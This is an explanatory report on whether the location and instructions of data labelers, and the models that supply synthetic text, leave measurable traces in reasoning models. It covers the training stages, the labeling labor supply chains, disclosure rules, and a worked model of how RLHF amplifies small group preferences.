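# Do Data Labelers and Synthetic Data Leave Traces in Reasoning Models?

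## Where people and other models enter the training of a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were early examples. Developers train these models on web pages, books, work by paid people, and text that other models wrote. The paid people, called labelers here and annotators in many papers, write, compare, grade or check training material. They often work through a vendor, a company that recruits labelers and sells their work to AI developers. They follow guidelines, the developer's or vendor's written instructions on how to judge or write.

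Suppose a developer trained the same model twice, once with labelers in Lagos and once with labelers in Ohio, and changed nothing else. Would the two models choose different words, reason in different languages, or take different positions on immigration? Similarly, what would a finished model do differently if another model had written its synthetic training text?

### What counts as a trace

A trace, in this sense, is a measurable feature of a model's output that would have been different had the labelers, or the model that supplied the text, been different. The idea has a formal precedent in research on memorization. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to know how much a single document changes a model. Their measure is the model's expected accuracy on that document after training on data that includes it, minus the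 expected accuracy after training on data that leaves it out. With two workforces in place of one document, the same comparison becomes:

trace = E[m(A(D + L₁))] − E[m(A(D + L₂))]

A is the training procedure, D is all the other training data, L₁ and L₂ are the contributions of the two workforces, and m is any chosen measurement, such as how often a certain word appears. E is an average over many training runs, which is needed because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models.

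That average takes a lot of compute to estimate. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each dataset they studied, each on a random quarter of the documents. A single pair of models is a poor substitute because, as *TRAP* (2026) points out in a study of privacy, the difference between them also reflects randomness in training. For a released reasoning model, researchers don't have even that pair. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the language of econometrics to explain that we can observe how a model behaves after training on some text, but not the counterfactual of how it would have behaved without that text. Anyone who studies released models has to use a substitute for the missing model, perhaps a rival company's model or an earlier version of the same one, and the substitute nearly always differs in more than its labelers.

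Resemblance alone also doesn't meet the definition. Zhang and colleagues found that text with many near-duplicates in the training data scores low on their measure, because removing one copy changes little. Labelers can be redundant in the same way. If labelers in Lagos favor a phrase that is also common on the web, a model may use the phrase without having gained anything from them.

Three claims need separate evidence: that labelers in different places label differently, that training data shapes models, and that a particular workforce caused a particular behavior. The third can be false even if the first two are true. For example, the labelers might differ only on questions the developer never asked them, or later training might erase the effect.

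### General text

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues text rather than answering questions, so it may well follow one quiz question with another.

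Labelers have little part in base training, but text from other models already enters at this stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its base model on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other developers add such material on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data for every stage of training. The institute put instruction data and chains of thought into a late phase of base training to prepare the model for the training that followed.

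### Example answers and worked solutions

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. For a reasoning model, each example includes a worked solution as well as the final result. A labeler who writes a solution gives the model whole sentences to imitate, so SFT is where a person's phrasing can most directly influence the model's.

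DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to tell whose phrasing a reasoning model uses. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, labelers rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains of thought in a more conversational style, a language model imitated their rewrites to produce more examples, and labelers checked the output. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The examples may plausibly explain the change, but DeepSeek had asked for the first person because users find it more engaging. Other labelers given the same instruction would presumably have written "I" too.

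Other models did most of this writing for Olmo 3. The SFT data for the smaller reasoning model contains about 2.27 million examples, and much of the reasoning in them comes from DeepSeek-R1 and from QwQ-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Ettinger and colleagues removed chains of thought that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Their need for this filter suggests that the borrowed text carried marks of its origin, but the filter doesn't show whether those marks would have survived in the finished model.

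### Comparisons

The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model to favor answers that somebody chose over answers that somebody rejected. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, labelers rank answers. Second, where several people judged the same answer, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model to score new answers. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward higher scores. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

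A comparison contains far less information about the labeler than an example answer does. It records only which of two texts the labeler preferred, and a model usually wrote both. Labelers cannot use comparisons to introduce a word the model never produces, but if the model already uses a word, labelers' shared preference for it could make the word more common over many thousands of comparisons.

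Preference data can come from models instead of people. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its own models had judged, four times each and in random order. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge to build the 200,000 pairs for their reasoning models. They took the chosen answer from a large Alibaba model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a model in the same family about a fiftieth of its size, assuming that the larger model reasons better. A model can therefore also influence another by supplying answers that the other is trained to avoid.

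### Problems with known answers

The final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sets reasoning models apart. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with an answer key, and code by running tests.

This leaves labelers much less room to influence the model. If the answer to a competition problem is 12, the answer key has to give 12 wherever its author lives. People can still influence which problems the model practices on. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics questions, along with coding, science and logic problems, all in Chinese or English, and it excluded proofs because a program could not easily judge them. The people who write problems may therefore affect what a model is good at, but they have almost no say over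 what counts as correct.

A reward for correct answers alone, however, does not constrain the language or style of the chain of thought. Two attempts that both arrive at 12 earn the same score, even if one is in plain English and the other slips into Chinese halfway through. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states that this kind of training reinforces any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. R1-Zero's reward covered the final answer and a formatting rule about where the reasoning should start and stop, and DeepSeek deliberately placed no other constraint on the reasoning. Language and style can then drift toward whatever happens to appear in successful attempts. According to *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, early experiments on mathematics and code frequently produced a mixture of English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral added a small bonus for attempts in which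 the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in one language, and the mixing largely stopped.

Many tasks have no answer key, so training on them again depends on human judgment. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a model scores each attempt against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that people had written most of the rubrics in use so far. Rubrics can also grade the reasoning itself. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), covers work that penalizes spurious steps in mathematical solutions which a simple right-or-wrong check would accept. Whoever writes such a rubric helps decide how the model reasons, unlike the author of an answer key.

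In practice, the order of the stages is less neat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that developers of commercial systems revise their preference data, policies and reward models in repeated rounds. A habit that appears late in training may therefore have come from material that entered early.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a student model on text from a teacher model. For reasoning models, it is mostly ordinary SFT with the teacher's chains of thought as the examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists it among the common recipes, with datasets from about ten thousand examples to more than a million. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples to turn six models from Alibaba and Meta into small reasoning models. A closer form of copying trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Mistral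 did this for the smallest model in *Ministral 3* (2026). Through distillation, labelers can indirectly influence models whose developers never hired them. DeepSeek's labelers restyled the reasoning that helped train R1, and R1 then wrote reasoning for Olmo 3's chat and safety examples, so a preference for "I" in DeepSeek's instructions could in principle have passed to Olmo 3.

### Three kinds of trace

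Vocabulary and register (a text's formality and tone) are the easiest features to measure, because counting words is enough, but they can easily be misinterpreted because many sources supply the same words.

The language used in reasoning is the share of the chain of thought in English, Chinese or another language. The chain of thought may be in a different language from the question and the answer, and a user who sees only the answer will not notice.

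Values are the positions a model takes on questions with no purely factual answer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured them by putting 550 such questions to models at successive points in post-training. Another model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and the researchers averaged the results by topic. SFT did the most to set these positions, and standard preference data rarely changed them. On immigration, a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38 after SFT on conversations between real users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but by only 0.01 after SFT on a synthetic set of task instructions. This shows that training text shapes values, but it is weaker evidence about the influence of GPT-3.5 in particular, because the two datasets also contain different questions.

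### Rival causes

Any feature that looks like a trace of labelers or of a teacher model could have come from elsewhere, most obviously from general training text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated text in African American English as less professional in tone than text in standard American English. The nine organizations probably did not all hire the same labelers, so the bias more likely came from text that all the models learned from. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because developers can share vendors and some train their models on one another's output.

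Guidelines are harder to separate from labelers, because labelers carry them out. In the arrangement Coyne describes, labelers try to answer as the designers would, and the designers check the labelers' answers against "gold" answers they wrote themselves. The better this works, the less it matters who the labelers are. Guidelines can also reach a model without going through labelers. OpenAI (2024) explains in its system card for o1 that the model can reason about the company's safety policies when responding. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that models commonly fail to follow the principles their developers write down, so a departure from the guidelines does not point to the labelers.

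The training algorithm affects a model's stances even when the data stay fixed. Bhatia and colleagues ran three preference-optimization methods on one dataset. The average probability of a stance supporting action on climate change rose by 0.20 with one method, 0.27 with another and 0.01 with DPO. They consider all three shifts modest, but a researcher comparing two companies' models could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the companies' data labelers.

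The task itself can also leave traces in a model's reasoning. As R1-Zero trained, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after about 8,000 training steps. R1-Zero had no SFT stage, so no labeler had shown it a worked solution containing the word, and its reward did not depend on wording. The word probably came from the large amount of mathematical reasoning in the base model's training data, and practice on hard problems made it common.

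## What is documented about who labels, where and on whose instructions

To look for labelers' traces in a model, researchers first need to know who the labelers were, and developers rarely publish that. The public evidence comes from a few developers' papers, vendors' statements, journalism, workers' own accounts and job listings, which vary in reliability. Developers' papers are the best source because developers hired the labelers and know which model they worked on, but the most detailed paper dates from 2022. Vendors know where their workers live, but they choose which figures to release. Payslips and internal documents obtained by journalists are strong evidence about one site at one time. A single worker's account can show that an arrangement exists, but not how common it is.

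Job listings are weaker evidence still, since they show what a company advertises, not whom it pays. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, describes an investigation of thousands of listings from Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka. The reporters concluded that Mindrift recruits in bulk despite having little work to offer, because a large workforce impresses potential clients. Counting such listings by country would therefore reveal very little about who did the labeling.

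### One piece of work, from client to labeler

A former journalist whom The Verge and New York Magazine call Katya gave them an unusually complete account of one labeling job. 科技迷M (2026) published a Chinese version of their investigation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. An AI developer that wanted training data hired Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023. Another firm, Crossing Hurdles, advertised the work on LinkedIn as copywriting from $45 an hour and sent applicants to Mercor. An AI system interviewed Katya by video, and Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel with several hundred others, who wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

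Managers called the developer only "the client" and never explained what the data were for. The project stopped two days after Katya started and never resumed. A developer could have used her answers for SFT and her checklists as rubrics in reinforcement learning, so this work might well leave a trace. But Katya doesn't know whether the client used any of it, or for which model.

Workers can identify the client more easily when they use its software. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman, under the pseudonym Grace, who worked nights in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. Grace knew that the client was Meta because Sama's staff worked in Meta's apps, and Meta's software recorded their breaks and output. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work. Sama supplied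 trainers for Meta's AI systems, including the one in its Ray-Ban glasses, but Arends does not indicate that they wrote or ranked answers for Meta's language models.

Big clients also share vendors. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by SOMO, a Dutch research center on multinational companies, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) adds that Amazon alone uses 18, and that all five except Google use the vendor Appen. Google had ended its contract with Appen after workers in the United States asked for a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. Shared vendors make it harder to find traces by comparing two companies' models, because if the same people labeled for both, both models could carry the same trace and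 the comparison would miss it.

### The early labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the fullest account by a developer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI, a vendor, and Upwork, a website for freelancers. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers by models. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 responded. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with 5% each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The percentages fit 18 answers, in which case 22% would be four people, 17% three and 5% one.

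The survey is weak evidence of where ChatGPT's English came from. About half of the labelers did not respond. The survey asked for nationality, not residence or first language, and OpenAI did not report how much of the data each respondent had produced. No respondent was Nigerian or Kenyan, but some of the people who didn't respond could have been. An automatic classifier labeled about 96% of the instructions as English, and OpenAI thought the real share might be 99% or more. Labelers from at least ten countries were therefore working almost entirely in English, so any trace of their nationality would have to be a preference for some English usages over others.

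Anthropic's labelers in the same period came mostly from a different population. The company's 2022 papers on training and stress-testing its early assistant describe crowdworkers in the United States, whom it recruited through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

OpenAI also contracted Sama in Kenya to help filter toxic content, work that is easily confused with ranking chatbot answers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023) dates the start of the work to November 2021, when OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text snippets to Kenya. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. In a statement to TIME, quoted by the link-sharing site Seenthis, OpenAI confirmed that Sama's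 employees had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which the company later built into ChatGPT. Few other public records connect labelers in a named country to a named chatbot so firmly.

According to TIME, the workers read and classified examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. In this reported work, they did not write a chatbot's answers or choose between two answers. Their labels could affect which topics ChatGPT avoids, and Kenyans may define hate speech differently from Americans. But a label such as "hate speech" contains no sentence for a model to imitate, so the Sama contract is poor evidence for any claim about ChatGPT's vocabulary.

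### Remotasks leaves Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

Scale AI began in 2016, and its clients came to include OpenAI. The Pulitzer Center recounts that in 2017 Scale launched Remotasks, a platform where people around the world could sign up for labeling tasks. The platform gave Scale a large, cheap workforce. Workers in the Philippines quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said they often earned far less than the minimum wage, which was between $6 and $10 a day depending on the region. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation which found that Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale owned it.

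In March 2024 Remotasks abruptly closed to workers in several countries. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes an email telling Kenyan users that the platform was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". In the email, Remotasks took them off their current projects and promised to pay for completed work, but gave no reason. The news site Rest of World reported that Remotasks had also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan. According to Jon Gold's summary of that report for Computerworld, many workers found out only when they tried to log in. Remotasks had also blocked new sign-ups in Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024), a collection of interviews by a former Remotasks worker in Nairobi, reports that thousands of accounts were closed in African countries.

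Scale's explanations for the closures are not quite consistent. In 2024 a spokesperson attributed them to "enhanced security protocols" and the lack of warning to an administrative error. By October 2025, the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, was considering legal action over unpaid wages. Scale then acknowledged to AFP (2025) that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said that it had closed accounts for breaking its internal rules and had paid for all completed tasks.

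Scale's reason for the withdrawal affects what can be learned by comparing models from before and after it. The withdrawal looks like a natural experiment, a comparison based on a change the researchers did not arrange, and has already prompted such a comparison of Meta's Llama models. If Scale closed the accounts to get rid of fraud or careless work, the quality of its data may have changed along with the nationality of its labelers, and either change could explain a difference between earlier and later models.

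Some of the workers may not have left. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in labeling accounts, in which the owner of an American or European account hires someone in a poorer country to do the tasks and the two split the pay. One WhatsApp group that AlgorithmWatch found was called "Remotask Accounts". A Kenyan who lost an account in March 2024 could in principle have kept working through a German account, and Scale's records of where its labels came from would then be wrong.

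The biggest gap in these accounts is what tasks the workers did. Six months before the closures, Scale AI said in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) that employees and contractors around the world supported its RLHF work. But Remotasks also labeled data for other kinds of AI, such as laser scans for self-driving cars. None of these accounts gives the number of Kenyan, Nigerian or Pakistani workers who had written or ranked text for a chatbot, or names the chatbot. It is plausible that some of them did this work, and the closures can affect a language model's style only to the extent that they did.

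### The workforce of 2025 and 2026

Since then, the best-paid part of the industry has moved toward professionals. 科技迷M's Chinese-language investigation links this shift to work that no program can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars for experts to write down in detail what good work in their field looks like.

Mercor is the best-documented vendor of this kind, largely because it publicizes its numbers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that 80% of them were in the United States. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the labs Mercor supplies and, citing Bloomberg, reports that it pays contractors more than $2 million a day. Competitors include Turing, Micro1 and Surge AI, which works with Anthropic. Bianet's *Humans in the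 machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more in this market, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) found a few people earning much more. But Mercor also says that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, and $2 million a day averages less than $500 a week for each of them. Most of them presumably earn much less than the top rates or work few hours.

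Some data workers in the United States are poorly paid. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which a union of Alphabet workers produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A union's survey may attract the most dissatisfied workers, so these figures may not hold for all American labelers. They do show that "US-based" covers both a search rater on food assistance and a lawyer moonlighting for Mercor, and the two might well prefer different answers.

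Low-paid work continues outside the United States, where researchers have surveyed it more widely. In 2023, TIME reported that the Oxford project Fairwork had surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries and found that none of 15 platforms met basic standards of fair work. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* describes interviews with more than 5,000 data workers across the 27 countries of the European Union. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, by Wangari and Vaidyanathan, reports on a map that places outsourced workers in 39 African countries. None of these surveys sampled the labelers of a particular language model, so their country lists show where such workers can be found but not what share of a model's labeling any country contributed.

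The pay figures below come from very different kinds of evidence.

| Workers | Pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in law, medicine and finance, jobs open to US residents, December 2026 | $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform | Advertised rates that a job site, AITraining.jobs, collected from platforms |
| Data workers in the United States | $15 an hour (median) | Survey of 160 people by the Communications Workers of America and its partners |
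| Data workers in Brazil | Under $2 an hour (average) | Reporting by Dias |
| Sama employee in Nairobi on Meta's projects, 2026 | About $230 a month before tax | One worker's account to Arends |
| Venezuelan labeler in Colombia, 2025 | 5 to 25 cents a task | One worker's account to AFP |
| Sama employees in Kenya on OpenAI's project | $1.32 to $2 an hour after deductions | Payslips and other documents that TIME reviewed |

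Much of the African work that reporters describe in detail involves pictures, video or moderation. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed a Kenyan who had spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) opens with a man in Nairobi deciding at 3 a.m. whether video clips are in slow motion. Neither job would teach a reasoning model to write. The second article shows that Chinese developers also use Kenyan labelers, so a difference between Chinese and American models need not reflect a difference between Chinese and American labelers.

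Better-paid language work seems to be harder to get from Africa. Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable platforms shut out Nigerians. Together with Mercor's figures, this suggests that people in the United States now write a larger share of the worked answers and rubrics for leading models than they did in 2022. That is a guess based on one vendor's numbers and a handful of articles, and reporters may have missed much of the text work done in Africa and Asia.

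### What the guidelines ask for

Even a complete list of labelers would not show how far they could follow their own taste. In instructions excerpted in the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI asked labelers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer was clear, didn't ramble, and was "sensitive to internationality", for example by not assuming that "football" meant American football. For most tasks, labelers were to value truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

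Those rules applied to the final evaluation, but for the training data OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness first. The same 40 people could therefore have rejected an answer under one set of instructions and chosen it under the other. An outsider who saw only the resulting models might have attributed a change to the labelers rather than to OpenAI's instructions.

OpenAI also chose its labelers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. This should have weakened any effect of nationality, because people whose judgments differed most from the researchers' were less likely to be hired. Even so, two of the chosen labelers agreed on which answer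 was better only about 73% of the time. Both personal preference and inconsistency could have contributed to the disagreement.

The instructions gave labelers more freedom over wording than over content. The published excerpts cover how to treat a false premise about Hillary Clinton, but not which variety of English to write or which of two equally clear words to prefer. In borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. People in Manila and Chicago may have different ideas about how formal or apologetic such an assistant should be. If InstructGPT's labelers left a trace, it is more likely to be in tone and vocabulary than in answers on sensitive subjects, where OpenAI's instructions were most specific.

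Guidelines can also be openly political. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had instructed its labelers (which it calls tutors) in an internal training document to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A progressive labeler who followed these instructions would have pushed xAI's chatbot Grok away from their own opinions. If Grok's answers moved to the right as a result, the cause would be xAI's management, regardless of where the labelers lived.

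Leaks matter because current guidelines are rarely public. Dias says training materials on the big platforms are confidential, and Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information outside its own channels. Advisor Perspectives says Mercor's contractors write rubrics under strict non-disclosure agreements, and compares the task to designing the bar exam. These experts have more influence over what counts as a good answer than InstructGPT's labelers did. A lawyer who writes a rubric for a legal memo is in effect writing the guidelines, which a model or another worker then applies to thousands of attempts. Personal and national habits, such as a preference for American legal style, could enter the rubric.

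Written guidelines also have less effect when workers lack the time or training to follow them. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America and its partners, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Dias found that some Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen, at about ten cents a post and 40 posts an hour, asked ChatGPT to classify the posts for them because of that pressure and the lack of adequate guidelines. A developer that bought such labels as the judgments of Brazilians would have received some of ChatGPT's output instead. Even complete and correct records of who did the work would not reveal the substitution.

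### What developers have to disclose

Disclosure rules in the European Union and California cover training data in more detail than the people who produced it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data, including which models generated the synthetic data. It does not cover where labelers live or what instructions they received. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the types of labels and whether they used synthetic data. Developers do not have to identify the labelers. Outsiders may therefore learn more from these rules about teacher models than about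 labelers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a voluntary scheme, scores developers on 100 indicators. Disclosing three of them would help greatly to identify a workforce: the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions for producing it, and the pay, location and legal protection of the people who did the work. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from substantial changes to the indicators. Other evidence also points to growing secrecy. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and now rank last and second to last.

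Bommasani and colleagues (2025) asked developers to report on themselves for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Scores rose, and the average developer released new information on about 17 indicators, but data labor remained one of the areas in which nearly all developers disclosed little.

Even a fully public dataset does not always show which people shaped it. Olmo 3's training data are public, but they include reasoning text generated by DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. A researcher who wants to know which people shaped that text has to find out who labeled data for those two companies, where, and on whose instructions.

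Some workers have used privacy law to find out whom they worked for. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that five African content moderators asked their employers for the personal data held on them. One of them, Kauna Malgwi, had moderated Facebook posts for Sama. Sama sent her some payslips and part of her non-disclosure agreement but did not mention that it had passed her data to Meta. She learned this when she asked Facebook directly and its reply indicated that Sama had done so. A request like hers can connect a worker to a client, but it cannot show which model the work went into. To identify the model, a researcher would need the client's own record of which labels entered which training run, and neither the European template nor the California law requires a developer to publish one.

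## How a group's preferences could be passed on and enlarged

Even without those records, the standard theory of post-training gives a rough idea of how much changing the workforce could matter. Training on example answers should pass on a group's habits at about their original strength, while training on comparisons between answers can turn a group's slight preference into a strong habit in the model.

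SFT is the simpler case. A model that imitated its examples perfectly would use each wording as often as the examples do. If 57% of the labelers' answers were formal, about 57% of the model's would be too.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

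P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If a and b have equal rewards, a labeler has a 50% chance of choosing a. The chance rises to 73% if a's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. A developer can estimate the gap in rewards from the labelers' choices. If they chose a over b in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

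The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the goal as:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π stands for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the starting model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, and β sets the price of moving away. At the best trade-off, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has to be the same for every answer y. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability toward the first would improve the total. Setting the two sides equal for a and b gives:

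π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The output odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that grows very quickly with the reward gap. DPO uses the same relation, so in theory it has the same optimum.

Suppose two groups of labelers compare a formal and an informal wording of the same answer. Group A prefers the formal wording 60% of the time and group B 45%. If A supplies 80% of the labels, the pooled preference for the formal wording is 57% and the reward gap is 0.28. At β = 0.1, even starting odds become about 17 to 1 in favor of the formal wording. If A supplies only 20% and each group's preferences stay the same, the pooled preference is 48%, the gap is −0.08, and the odds become about 0.45 to 1, which favors the informal wording.

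| Share of labels from group A | Pooled preference for formal wording | Formal share of the model's output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 57% | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% |
| One third | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% | 31% |
| None | 45% | 12% |

The enlargement comes entirely from dividing by β. With even starting odds, a model trained at β = 1 would reproduce the pooled preference exactly, much as SFT does. Setting β = 0.1 would raise the labelers' odds to the tenth power. A preference of 52.4%, about what researchers have measured for some words chatbots overuse, would then become odds of 2.6 to 1.

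The final rate also depends on how often the starting model used the formal wording. If it did so in 1% of answers, the first workforce would raise that to about 14% and the second would lower it to less than 0.5%. The odds of formal wording are 37 times as high under the first workforce as under the second, whatever the starting rate.

### Why real effects should be smaller

For a single round of training, these figures are best treated as an upper bound, because developers usually stop before the optimum, partly to avoid extreme results. Xiao and colleagues infer from public remarks that OpenAI has done this. Indirect evidence also suggests that real training stops short of the optimum. With unlimited data and the same β, DPO and the reinforcement learning method PPO should reach the same optimum, but when Bhatia and colleagues ran both on one dataset, the two methods shifted a model's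 stances by different amounts.

A reward model also has to infer what the labelers liked from their choices. If the formal answers were also longer, it may learn to reward length instead of formal wording. Small samples add noise. If a workforce prefers the formal wording 48% of the time, a sample of 100 comparisons will still show a majority for it about three times in ten. Training enlarges this chance majority just as it enlarges a real preference. A sample that reached 53% by chance would give odds of 3.3 to 1 in favor of the formal wording, which an outsider could easily mistake for the labelers' taste.

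Guidelines shrink the difference between groups before training begins. If instructions brought group A down to 52% and group B up to 48%, the two workforces would produce odds of 1.6 to 1 and 0.62 to 1. The winner would still change, but its margin would be much smaller. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT dealt with content far more than wording, so they probably did the least to reduce differences in style preferences.

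A preference for formal wording also competes with other goals, such as accuracy. If 90% of labelers prefer an answer because it is right, its reward lead is 2.2, about eight times the lead from formal wording in the example. A formal answer will lose where the formality makes it less accurate or less clear. Labelers' taste has the most influence when answers are otherwise equally good.

A comparison conveys a labeler's political or moral opinion only if the two answers express different opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets take nearly the same stances. A conservative and a progressive labeler could therefore rank thousands of these pairs without teaching the model much about their politics.

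The bound can fail if the developer repeats the process. If a second round starts from the first round's model, with the same labelers and the same β, the factor of 17 applies again and the odds reach about 280 to 1. Commercial developers work in repeated rounds, though they may change the labelers, the guidelines and the penalty between rounds.

### What happens to a minority's view

Labelers often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), several people in the United States and Germany rated the same chatbot answers on five-point scales, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

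Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the most extreme result of training on divided opinions. If 51% of labelers prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that maximizes reward with no penalty for moving away from its starting model will always give the first. With the penalty, the outcome depends on its weight, β. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. This happens even if the reward model has learned the 51–49 split perfectly, so hiring more labelers or training a better reward model would not prevent it.

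The penalty also preserves the starting model's own leanings. When labelers split evenly between two views, the reward gap is zero and the model's starting odds don't change. A model that favored one view nine to one before training still does afterward, so we can't infer anything about who did the labeling from how rarely the other view appears.

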